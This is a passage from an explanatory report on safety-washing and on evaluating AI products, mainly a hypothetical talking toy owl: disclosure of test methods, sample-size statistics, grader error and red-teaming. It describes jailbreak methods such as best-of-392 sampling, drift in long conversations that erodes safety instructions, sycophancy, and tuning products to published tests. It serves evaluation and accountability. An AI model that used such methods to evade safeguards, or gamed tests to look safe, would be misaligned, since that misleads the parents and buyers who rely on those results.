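How a claim should be classified can change with what the company knows. An honest error becomes safety-washing, or worse, if the company leaves the old claim on its website after learning of the failure. Outsiders can rarely prove what a company knew or intended, so it helps that the definition requires only comparing the claim with the evidence. But critics can then also accuse a company of safety-washing when it did careful work and didn't write any of it up.

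### Principles and commitments

Both safety-washing and sincere attempts to do better most often start with published principles. Brundage and colleagues found that AI companies and researchers had widely adopted ethics principles, and that many sets of principles converged on safety, security, fairness and privacy. But the principles were non-binding and open to interpretation, and it was often unclear what anyone had to do differently because of them.

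The White House sought firmer assurances in 2023 by securing eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on subjects such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published scores for all 16 companies that had signed by then. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions for each company, making 480 decisions in total. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on about 76 percent of the decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

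The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed red-teaming that covered all the risks named in the commitments. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish what they did, and they have good reason not to detail their defenses against theft. The scoring could also be generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images. Meta's partnerships with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse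 material. The scores measure how well outsiders could confirm that companies kept their commitments, and on average they could confirm about half.

Wang and colleagues blamed some of this on the wording. A commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" doesn't make clear whether a company must hire more people, give them a veto over releases or merely have such a team. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that they had been met.

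### Test results for agents

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, show the gap between a policy and a result more directly. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do and little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents in more depth, using public documents and correspondence with the developers.

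Half of the 30 agents came with a reference to a published safety framework, but only five came with any results from the developer's own safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the agents. Nine agents had published scores on capability tests, often without matching information about safety. Staufer and colleagues suggested this pattern amounted to "a weaker form of 'safety-washing'", in which the frameworks stay general and companies choose which evidence to release.

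Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself. Any documents for the others covered the underlying model, but an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and instructions. Naming an outside tester can add little evidence. HubSpot named a firm that had tried to break into its business product, Breeze, but published neither the method nor the results.

Staufer and colleagues counted only what they could find and did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The companies probably have unpublished results for some of the missing tests.

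### Hiring tools from small vendors

The best evidence about small companies is older and comes from recruitment software. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined 18 vendors of tools that score job applicants from questionnaires, games or video interviews. Fourteen of the vendors had 50 or fewer employees. In April 2019 the researchers read every page of the vendors' websites, downloaded their reports and watched their webinars, then compared the vendors' claims about bias with the published support for them.

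Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias at least in general terms, and seven explicitly discussed legal compliance or unequal effects of their own tools. Only three gave any details of validation, which means checking that a score predicts how well someone does the job. One of them published several studies, one a small case study and one a partial description. Two more vendors said that they had validated their tools but didn't show how, and the researchers recorded no information about validation for the other 13.

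Some of the claims were strong. The vendor Knockri said its AI was unbiased "because of its full spectrum database". PredictiveHire's website argued that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable", but a company can measure a fault without being able to remove it.

Vendors that made concrete claims about removing bias relied on the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law. An employer may be at legal risk if a tool selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the group selected most often. If 50 percent of male applicants pass, for example, at least 40 percent of female applicants should. Someone could check a claim to meet this rule, but a tool that picked applicants at random would usually meet it too, and would be useless for hiring. A vendor can therefore truthfully announce that its tool meets the rule without showing employers whether the tool works.

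Raghavan and colleagues did not set out to expose the vendors. Many of the vendors were founded to make hiring fairer, and some may have done more than their websites showed. The findings are from 2019, and the companies may have changed since.

### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure ability

"Safetywashing" has another meaning in AI research, one that doesn't require anyone to mislead the public. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. It combined each model's results on tests of general ability into a single capabilities score, then checked how closely results on supposed safety benchmarks correlated with that score.

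Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness, were closely tied to general capability and to the amount of computing used in training. Scores for bias and for resistance to attacks that adapt to the model were relatively weakly tied to capability. More capable models tended to score worse on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A developer could therefore report progress on many safety benchmarks simply by building a bigger model. According to the paper, this makes it possible to pass off ordinary progress as safety work, though this often happens inadvertently.

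If a model becomes more truthful, the improvement is real whatever the reason, and a user may not care what the reason is. The reason matters more when a deployer claims to have fixed a fault. For example, a better safety score for the supplier's newest model is no evidence that the owl's maker has removed the cause of the fault in the owl.

### Whether a promise can bind a company later

People usually defend published principles by saying that they let others hold a company to its commitments. Wang and colleagues could score the 16 companies only because those companies had signed a public text. They cite an earlier index by Ranking Digital Rights, which scored technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. A study based on interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups found that this index gave campaigners useful information.

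This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer a company with principles to one with none, other things being equal. But a promise binds a company only if someone can tell when the company has broken it. People can check Curio's assurance that its toys don't discuss adult themes, but not a pledge to take child safety seriously. Someone also has to do the checking, and Wang and colleagues' main criticism of the White House commitments was that nobody had set up a way to monitor them. They suggested that companies publish a report six months after signing.

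### From large companies to small ones

Most of this evidence comes from large or well-known companies. The agent index included only products that had heavy public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer already prominent in AI safety initiatives. Among the White House signatories, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten. Small deployers have fewer people to write safety documents and face less press pressure to do so, so they probably disclose even less. Large companies were also more likely to use the EPA's Audit Policy, according to *Corporate self policing and the environment*, which compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 violators that didn't.

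However, thin disclosure is harder to interpret when it comes from a small company. When a company with thousands of engineers publishes no safety results, a buyer can reasonably suspect that it is withholding unflattering ones. A toy company with twelve employees may have no results to withhold because it never tested its toy. That reflects better on the company's honesty than hiding bad results would, but it gives the buyer no more reason to think the toy is safe.

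Small companies also depend more on parts they can't examine. Raghavan and colleagues noted that hiring vendors often bought their facial analysis from other firms and lacked the ability or resources to audit it thoroughly. A toy maker has the same problem with the language model in its toy. But it has an advantage over the companies in these studies if it sells a single product for a single purpose. A few people could spend a week holding hour-long conversations with a toy owl and publish what it said, whereas nobody can test everything a general-purpose agent might do.

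## Disclosed test methods and how many tests are enough

Suppose the owl's maker does this and then announces, "We held 200 conversations with the repaired owl and found no failures." That is much better than claiming "rigorous review", but a parent still can't tell how safe the owl is. The conversations may have lasted a minute each. The testers may have used a newer model than the one in the owls on sale, or counted only swearing as a failure.

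### What a test report has to state

A reader needs eight pieces of information to judge the result. The owl's maker might supply them like this:

1. System version and settings. The testers used model M as the supplier offered it on March 3, with version 14 of the owl's instructions, the reply filter on, and the same randomness setting as in customers' owls.
2. Definition of failure. A conversation fails if the owl names a place to find knives, medicines, matches or cleaning products, even if it also tells the child to ask an adult.
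3. Source of the prompts. Two nursery teachers wrote 40 scenarios, including the cooking game that exposed the fault, and the testers improvised from them.
4. Length. Every conversation lasted an hour.
5. Number of runs. The testers played each scenario five times, which makes 200 conversations.
6. Graders and their errors. Two people read every transcript. The company had mixed in 31 old transcripts with known failures, and the readers caught 30 of them.
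7. All results, including bad ones. In an earlier round, with version 13 of the instructions, the owl failed in two of 60 conversations. The company changed the instructions and started again.
8. Results before and after the change. The unrepaired owl failed in 31 of 100 conversations based on the same scenarios, and the repaired one in none of 200.

All of this fits on a page, and a company that had tested properly would already know it.

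Most of these items overlap with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard that lists 28 things AI developers should report when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer gets a full point, half a point or nothing for each. For example, stating that the graders mostly agreed earns half a point, and giving a statistic for their agreement earns the full point.

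A high score shows only that a developer described its tests well. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe, because a clear report can describe a bad test. If the owl's maker reported that its test consisted of 200 one-minute conversations, the report could score well, and readers would know to ignore the result.

### What a small company can manage

A small company can do most of this. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that many took only a few sentences. The graders in their samples have doctorates in microbiology, but a nursery teacher would be qualified to grade an AI owl character made for young children.

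Official guidance has also begun to address deployers. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which names deployers among its main readers. It suggests that automated tests may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, followed in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It describes which steps a tester with few resources should prioritize as an open question. Both documents deal mainly with what models can do, and the Network's document excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so a toy maker has to adapt the advice.

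A toy maker should probably prioritize long conversations and complete transcripts, because it can't add either afterwards. It can improve its definition of failure later and grade the same transcripts again. Publishing the transcripts is also easy. Two hundred hours of talk might come to 1.2 million words, which is a small file, and if the testers were adults, no child's privacy is at stake. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a prerequisite for judging the safety of AI agents. The Princeton researchers examined transcripts from simulated customer service and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the overall scores had hidden.

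A small company has the least control over one item, the model's version. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that a provider can change its configuration in ways that are hard to detect from average scores. The owl's maker can at least record the model's name, the provider and the date.

### Repeated runs

The testers played each scenario five times because a single run can mislead. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks five times each. They set the randomness to zero where the model allowed it, but the outcomes still varied, partly because of how busy servers group requests. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Over 24 months of releases, the models became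 much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, so a toy maker can't assume that a newer model will be more reliable. The tasks involved web research and customer service, so the figures for toys may differ.

Repeated runs also help a company find the fault. Suppose an owl fails in 10 percent of test conversations. If it always fails in the same four of 40 scenarios, the company knows what to work on. Occasional failures across all 40 would not narrow down the fault. The Princeton researchers make this point about AI agents and note that two models with identical accuracy can differ in this way.

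### The rule of three

How much do 200 clean conversations prove? If an owl fails in a share p of conversations, one conversation goes well with probability 1 − p. A run of n independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which so clean a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and:

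p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 200 conversations without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/200, or 1.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If families hold 5,000 conversations a day with their owls, a 1.5 percent rate would mean 75 failures a day, and the company's test would still have had about a 5 percent chance of finding none. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

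| Clean conversations | Failure rate still allowed | Possible failures a day at 5,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 500 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 75 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | one every 20 days |

Five people could hold 200 hour-long conversations in a working week, so they would need 15 weeks for the 3,000 in the table's fourth row. A program that types the child's side of the conversation could finish much faster, but it would not test speech recognition, which causes some of a toy's worst mistakes.

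One failure in 200 conversations gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2.4 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for no failures. A company that finds one failure therefore has little statistical reason to hide it.

The bound applies only to conversations like those in the test. For example, a test of two hundred polite chats about dinosaurs bounds the failure rate only for similar chats. Harder test conversations come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

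### Why replies are not independent trials

The rule of three requires independent trials, so the company should count conversations rather than replies, because replies in the same conversation influence one another. Once a conversation has drifted toward knives, for example, one bad reply makes the next more likely. Ten conversations with 100 clean replies each therefore don't show that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent, as 1,000 independent replies would.

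Take an owl that drifts in one conversation out of ten and then gives 50 bad replies. Overall, 5 percent of its replies are bad. If those bad replies were scattered independently, a run of 1,000 clean ones would be practically impossible. Because they come in clusters, ten test conversations will miss them all 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). The company would then claim a rate below 0.3 percent for an owl whose real rate is 5 percent. Counting conversations gives a more honest answer, since ten clean conversations still allow 26 percent of conversations to fail. (The exact formula gives 26 percent; the 3/n shortcut gives 30, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

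Conversations can also depend on one another, as they do in the owl's test, which used 40 scenarios five times each. If the owl always fails in a camping game that nobody thought of, repeating the other 40 scenarios won't reveal it. On the most cautious reading, the company ran only 40 independent tests, and the owl could still fail in about 7 percent of all possible scenarios. If a company can run only 200 conversations, 200 different scenarios would give a better estimate of the failure rate, while 40 repeated ones would show more clearly which scenarios cause trouble. A company with a statistician can get some of both benefits from a method that NIST published in February 2026, which separates differences between test questions from other sources of variation. NIST tried it on 22 models.

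### Pieces Technologies

Demonstrating a very low failure rate requires a very large test. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products and gave it patient data.

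On September 18, 2024, Texas announced a settlement with Pieces in the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), alleging that Pieces had made false and misleading statements about accuracy. The agreement was worded more cautiously. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Texas considered the advertised rate "likely inaccurate" and thought the claims "may have violated" its deceptive trade practices law.

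Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". It also said that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which Pieces described as voluntary. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces said the state could end it after one year on request. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* reports that the agreement involved no payment. The agreement did not establish whether the advertised rate was true.

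Under the agreement, whenever Pieces advertises a figure about its AI's output, it must either disclose what the figure means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products, including risks to patients.

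By the rule of three, a claim of less than 1 severe error per 100,000 outputs needs about 300,000 reviewed outputs with no severe errors (3/0.00001). Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had recently announced more than 5.4 million summaries, so 300,000 would be less than 6 percent of them. Reviewing that many would be harder than collecting them. If a clinician needed five minutes to check each summary against the patient's record, the work would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person working full time.

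Even a successful review on that scale would leave a hospital with questions about what the rate measures. Fierce Healthcare reports that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent, the same number as for "severe" hallucinations, so a hospital would want to know how the two terms differ. It would also want to know whether the rate is per summary or per statement. If each summary contains 20 statements, one error per 100,000 statements means one bad summary in about 5,000, rather than one in 100,000.

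Disclosing the definition and method is cheaper for a small company than hiring an auditor, and it lets every buyer judge the figure. An auditor makes more sense if the method contains trade secrets or if buyers lack the expertise to assess it. But a disclosed method supports the claim only if the company reviewed enough outputs, so the company should also disclose how many it reviewed.

### Who grades the answers

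Few companies would pay for 12 years of reading, so they often use another AI model as the grader. Any grader can raise false alarms or miss failures. A false alarm is easy to correct, because someone can read the flagged transcript and dismiss it. A missed failure is more serious because it makes the product look safer than it is.

If a grader catches only a share s of real failures, a clean result limits only the rate of failures the grader would catch. The rule of three then becomes p ≈ 3/(n × s). Suppose the owl's maker replaces its two readers with an automated grader that catches 25 of the 31 known failures, or about 81 percent. After 200 clean conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is now about 1.9 percent, or about 93 failures a day instead of 75.

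If 1 percent of conversations fail, a grader that labels every conversation safe will miss every failure yet agree with careful human readers 99 percent of the time. The International Network recommends comparing automated grades with human judgments on a representative sample, which works well when many answers are wrong. But 200 random transcripts from an owl that fails 1 percent of the time contain only about two failures, too few to show what the grader misses. The owl's maker therefore mixed in transcripts with known failures. The result still somewhat overstates how many failures the grader catches, because failures that someone has already noticed are probably easier to spot.

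McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders favor models from their own family. A toy maker should therefore avoid using the supplier's model to grade the toy built on it. Human graders also need checking. Even established tests can have bad answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in one customer service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

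### Before and after

A company in a hurry will often repair its product without first measuring how often it failed, so it can't tell how much a clean retest means. If the owl named the knife drawer in only 5 percent of cooking games before the repair, ten replays would all go well about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10) even if the repair did nothing.

Small numbers can mislead even when a company measures both versions. Say an owl fails in three of ten conversations before a change and none of ten after it. That looks like a repair. Fisher's exact test, a method for comparing small counts, shows how easily luck could produce the same result. There were 20 conversations and three failures. If the change made no difference, the failures were equally likely to fall on any three of the 20. The chance that all three fell among the ten earlier conversations is:

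10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 0.105

The two-sided test also counts the opposite result, three failures after the change and none before, because that split is equally uneven. This doubles the figure to p ≈ 0.21, meaning that an ineffective change would produce a split this uneven about one time in five. Researchers commonly want a figure below 0.05 before they rule out luck. If the owl had failed in six of 20 conversations before the change and none of 20 after it, the figure would be 0.02, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement.

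But 20 clean conversations are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 14 percent, so a company with good evidence that its owl is better can still have very little evidence that it is safe.

A different comparison, between results with and without safeguards, can show what the safeguards contribute. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want developers of leading models to report both. In their trial with chemistry questions, OpenAI's o1 complied with 10 to 15 percent of dangerous requests, and GPT-4o with about half. Yet the two models showed similar dangerous knowledge, so anyone who got past o1's safeguards could do as much harm with it as with GPT-4o. Tests of refusals alone would not have shown this. The trial used only 39 dangerous questions, so the difference between 10 and 15 percent is about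 two questions.

A toy maker can't remove the safety training inside the supplier's model, but it can switch off its own instructions and filter for a test. If the owl names the drawer in 30 of 100 conversations without them and in none with them, the instructions and filter are working. If the owl never names the drawer with or without them, the scenarios may be too easy to expose the fault, or the model may have changed, so the clean result is weak evidence that the repair worked.

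FoloToy could have used a similar test to separate the effect of its own work on Kumma from any improvement in the model, by running the bear's old guardrails on the new model. If the bear had still behaved well, most of the improvement would have come from the supplier's model. The test is easy to run if the company keeps a copy of its old instructions and filter settings.

### Publishing the prompts

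A reasonable objection to this openness is that a company can tune its product to any test questions it has seen. The owl's maker could write a special rule for each of the 40 published scenarios, and the owl would pass them all but might still fail in a new one. The maker could also tune the owl to the test without meaning to cheat, by adjusting it until it passed and then reporting the pass.

The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in adjusting tests to bring out a model's abilities. It recommends separating the questions used for adjustments from those used for the final test, and suggests keeping 20 to 30 percent for the latter. With 40 scenarios, the owl's maker would have only eight to 12 for the final test, too few to support a claim of a low failure rate. The maker would do better to write several hundred, perhaps with help from parents,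 and leave 200 unused until the repair is finished.

The objection also applies much more to passes than to failures. A company that fails a test it has already seen has no excuse, so published prompts can still catch companies that did little or nothing.

When a company reports that its system passed, the best approach is to publish some of the test prompts and have someone outside the company keep the rest hidden. Readers can use the published prompts to judge whether the test is realistic. McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least one example and a statement of how typical it is. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a program NIST has started that tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen. Comparing results on the published and hidden prompts can reveal whether the company tuned its system to the published ones. If the owl fails in none of 100 conversations based on published scenarios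 and six of 100 based on hidden ones, Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.03, and the company has probably fitted its repair to the published set.

When test prompts are hidden, readers have to trust whoever holds them, because they can't see whether the test was easy. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to handle this for research papers about the most advanced models. Researchers would list each safety claim, its scope and the evidence needed to check it. They would publish that evidence if they safely could, and otherwise show it to reviewers in confidence. If they could do neither, they would have to narrow the claim and could no longer use it to justify releasing a model.

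Vishwarupe and colleagues had in mind tests that could help someone build a weapon. A toy maker can't give that reason for withholding a cooking-game test, though a clinical company can fairly refuse to publish real patients' records. Both companies could let an outsider see everything in confidence. The outsider would also have to keep writing new prompts, because once a company learns which hidden scenario its product failed, it can tune the product to pass that one as well.

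## The scope of red-teaming

An outsider who keeps inventing new prompts to make a product fail is red-teaming it. Companies often cite red-teaming as a reason to trust them. Bondu, a San Francisco company, sells a talking plush toy for children aged four to eight. Its web page *AI Child Safety* describes regular automated red-teaming with "hundreds of scenarios intended to trigger unsafe responses". The page doesn't give a failure rate or specify which languages the simulated children spoke or how long they talked.

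A deployer can truthfully say "We red-teamed it" whether one engineer spent a lunch break sending the system rude messages or ten specialists spent half a year testing it. A buyer can't interpret the result without knowing what the testers tried.

### What the testers tried

A test that finds no swearing is no evidence about whether the owl will say where the matches are. Testers who are short of time also tend to stick to harms that are easy to produce. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found this in some exercises that used crowds of paid or volunteer testers. These testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and harder problems may not have been tested at all. Feffer and colleagues want reports to name the significant risks that testers knowingly left untested.

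Testers also have to imitate children, usually based on an adult's idea of how a child behaves. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes how University of Washington researchers watched eight real children play with AI toys. The children started with curious, introductory questions, but they also showed frustration and antipathy. A test with a simulated child who chats politely for an hour would miss those reactions. Outside testers have the same difficulty. For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers tested Bondu and two other toys with accounts set to ages 6 to 13, so they did not test Bondu as a toy for a four-year-old.

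Product features multiply the number of combinations to test. Bondu's *FAQ* advertises more than 50 languages for subscribers, different personas, and a list of blocked topics that parents can edit. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, the security researcher Joseph Thacker (2026) noticed that the toy used both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. If Bondu ran 500 scenarios and spread them evenly over 50 languages, each language would get only ten, too few to rule out a high failure rate. If all 500 were in English, they would provide no evidence about how safe the toy is in Spanish. A small company can't test every combination, but it can list the ones it tested and limit its claim to those.

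Testers' skill matters most when they can change course. A program that works through a fixed list will not change its tests if the owl's answers become careless when it plays a pirate, whereas a person might spend the rest of the afternoon testing that role. Defenses that pass fixed tests often fail against testers who adapt.

The company should also decide in advance when the testers will stop. Suppose an owl fails in 10 percent of conversations, and a team holds ten conversations a day until it has a day without failures. Even if nobody changes the owl, the team has an 88 percent chance of getting such a day within five days. The company could then truthfully say that its final day of testing found no problems, but this would be almost no evidence that the owl is safe.

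### Drift in ordinary conversation

Red-teamers try to make the toy owl fail. Most children don't, but over an hour of play, a conversation can drift from a picnic to the contents of the kitchen cupboards. By then, the owl's safety instructions may be a small part of the text the model receives.

A toy can resist deliberate attacks and still fail this way, because a filter that looks for suspicious requests has little to detect when a child plays shop for an hour. Red-teaming shows whether someone can make the owl fail, while a drift test estimates how often it fails for children who aren't trying to break it.

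To test for drift, the owl's testers could play ordinary games and ask where the sharp things are after one minute, 20 minutes or an hour. They should ask only once per conversation, because the question changes the rest of the conversation. Say they hold 50 conversations of each length, and the owl fails in none of the one-minute conversations, one of the 20-minute ones and six of the hour-long ones. The overall failure rate is under 5 percent, but the rate after an hour is 12 percent. A company that held 900 one-minute conversations and 100 hour-long ones could report a failure rate of 1.2 percent for the same owl.

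Some failures appear only when a tester reads several turns together. A Common Sense Media tester, using an account for an eight-year-old, made a series of statements about self-harm. Bondu's toy responded appropriately and flagged the conversation for parents. In the next exchange it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and did not flag it. A grader who saw only that exchange might have taken it for ordinary talk about cleaning products.

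A toy may also carry context over from earlier conversations. According to Thacker, Bondu's server gave the model the child's profile and previous conversations as context. A toy that has talked to the same child for three months therefore works from different input than a new one, and testers with new accounts can't see what difference that makes.

### The "security theater" criticism

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues reviewed six AI red-teaming exercises, mostly run by large AI developers, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was, what it should cover or how to judge it. They concluded that offering it as a cure for every possible risk came close to security theater, meaning visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer.

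All six red-teaming exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The organizers published specific examples of harmful behavior in only half of the exercises. They often gave few details of their remedies, so outsiders had trouble telling whether the organizers had dealt with the risks. Still, Feffer and colleagues did not want companies to stop red-teaming, because in every case it had revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

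They proposed a list of questions to ask before, during and after the exercise. The questions cover which version the testers used, which guardrails it had, who the testers were, whether they had a time limit, who would see the findings, and how the company would check its remedies. The owl's maker could answer most of them in an afternoon.

In 2024 there was no standard for disclosing the results of red-teaming, and the standards published since are partial. STREAM, described earlier, covers tests for chemical and biological dangers, and the 2026 guidance from NIST and the International Network covers automated tests. Neither covers what a toy company should disclose about testers who spent a week trying to make a toy owl behave badly. Retailers may ask for this information before any standards body does. Amazon is introducing safety checks for AI toys, which Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is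 pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares to the screening of fire extinguishers and life jackets.

### Comparing attack success rates

Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts that produced harmful output. A company might announce that the rate fell from 34 percent to 4 percent after a fix, or that its toy's rate is half a competitor's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often mean very little.

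One example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a published comparison of two methods for getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. The new method appeared to succeed 89 percent of the time and the older one 31 percent. The researchers who ran the comparison had counted a single reply to each request for the older method, but for their own they had generated 392 replies, used a program to pick the one that looked most harmful, and counted a success if that reply complied. A request with a 1 percent chance of working on each try has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

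The owl's maker could make the same mistake without noticing. Before the repair, its testers play each scenario ten times and count the scenario as failed if any of the ten goes wrong. Afterward, they play each one only once. If the owl fails in 4 percent of plays both before and after the repair, the share of failed scenarios would fall from about 34 percent (1 − 0.96^10) to 4 percent. The company would announce a large improvement even though the repair had no effect.

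Even with the same counting rule, graders can distort the result. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both actually fail half the time, and a grader that judges about 80 percent of each system's replies correctly. The grader mostly raises false alarms on one system and mostly misses failures on the other, so the measured failure rates are 60 and 46 percent. A repaired owl may deflect questions in a new style, and a grader could easily make different mistakes on it than on the old one.

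Prompts can also be wrongly classed as harmful, so a system can score badly by answering them helpfully. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts about political activity.

These objections apply to rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming aims only to find examples of bad behavior. But a company that claims an improvement is comparing rates, so it should use the same prompts, number of tries and counting rule before and after the fix, and check its graders on both versions of the system.

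### A retest that can expose a narrow repair

The easiest way to make a complaint go away is to fix only what it described. If the owl's maker just blocks replies containing the word "knife", the cooking game from the complaint will run without a problem, but the server will still delete the safety instructions.

A retest can expose this if it includes five groups of conversations. In the invented results below, testers held 40 conversations in each group with the old owl, with the filtered owl, and with an owl whose server sends the safety instructions every time.

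| Group | What testers do | Old owl | Filter on "knife" | Instructions restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | Replay the cooking game from the complaint | 12 failures | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrases | Play the same game but ask for "the sharp thing for carrots" | 12 failures | 7 | 0 |
| New prompts, same harm | Ask about scissors, matches and bleach in other games | 13 failures | 13 | 1 |
| Long conversations | Play for two hours without steering toward danger | 7 failures | 6 | 0 |
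| Harmless prompts | Ask how to butter toast, or say "I cut my finger" | 1 wrong refusal | 15 | 2 |

A company that repeated only the original prompts could not tell the two repairs apart. The paraphrases begin to show the difference, and the new prompts show that the filter did nothing about other dangerous objects. Someone who hasn't seen the repair should write both the paraphrases and the new prompts, and the company should keep some of the prompts unused until the end.

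The harmless prompts test for over-blocking, which means refusing or deflecting requests the toy should handle. A toy that answers everything with "ask a grown-up" would pass every other group of prompts, but children would soon stop using it. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which attempts to make models safer made them refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

Graders should also check what the toy does when it avoids the failure they are testing for. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a plush toy for three-year-olds answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm. That reply would have passed a test that counted only sexual content as a failure.

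The restored owl still failed once with the new prompts, and 40 conversations per group are too few to show that failures are now rare. After running the fixed groups of conversations, the maker should give a few skilled people several days to attack the owl however they like.

### Bondu's unclaimed bounty

Bondu offered the public $500 for any inappropriate response from its toy and said that nobody had obtained one in over a year. This claim sounds much stronger than "we red-teamed it" because the searchers were outsiders with a reason to succeed.

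In January 2026 a neighbor who had ordered two Bondu toys asked Thacker whether they were safe. The company's website initially impressed him, and he asked his friend Joel Margolis, another security researcher, to help him look further. On January 10 Margolis found a Bondu web portal with a Google login. It was the company's administration panel, not the page for parents he had expected, and anyone with a Google account could open it. The panel held more than 50,000 transcripts of conversations with the toy, according to Senator Maggie Hassan's February letter to Bondu (Hassan, 2026). The researchers could also see children's names, birth dates and family members' names, and could update the toys' software and restart them.

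Margolis emailed Bondu's support team that afternoon and then contacted the chief executive on LinkedIn. Ten minutes after he sent the full report, Bondu took the portal offline. Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026) reports that the company relaunched it the next day with authentication measures. Bondu's engineers looked for similar faults and found several more. Thacker praised the response. Bondu concluded from its access logs that nobody except the two researchers had got in. Hassan asked the company for the basis of that finding and a description of its pre-release security testing.

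None of this made the bounty claim false, but it was weak because Bondu didn't say how many people had searched or how much effort they had put in. Suppose the toy gave an inappropriate response in one of every 100 hour-long attempts. If 300 people had each tried for an hour, there would be a 5 percent chance that all of them failed. If ten had tried, the chance would be 90 percent. The rule of three can't be applied to an unclaimed bounty without knowing the number of trials.

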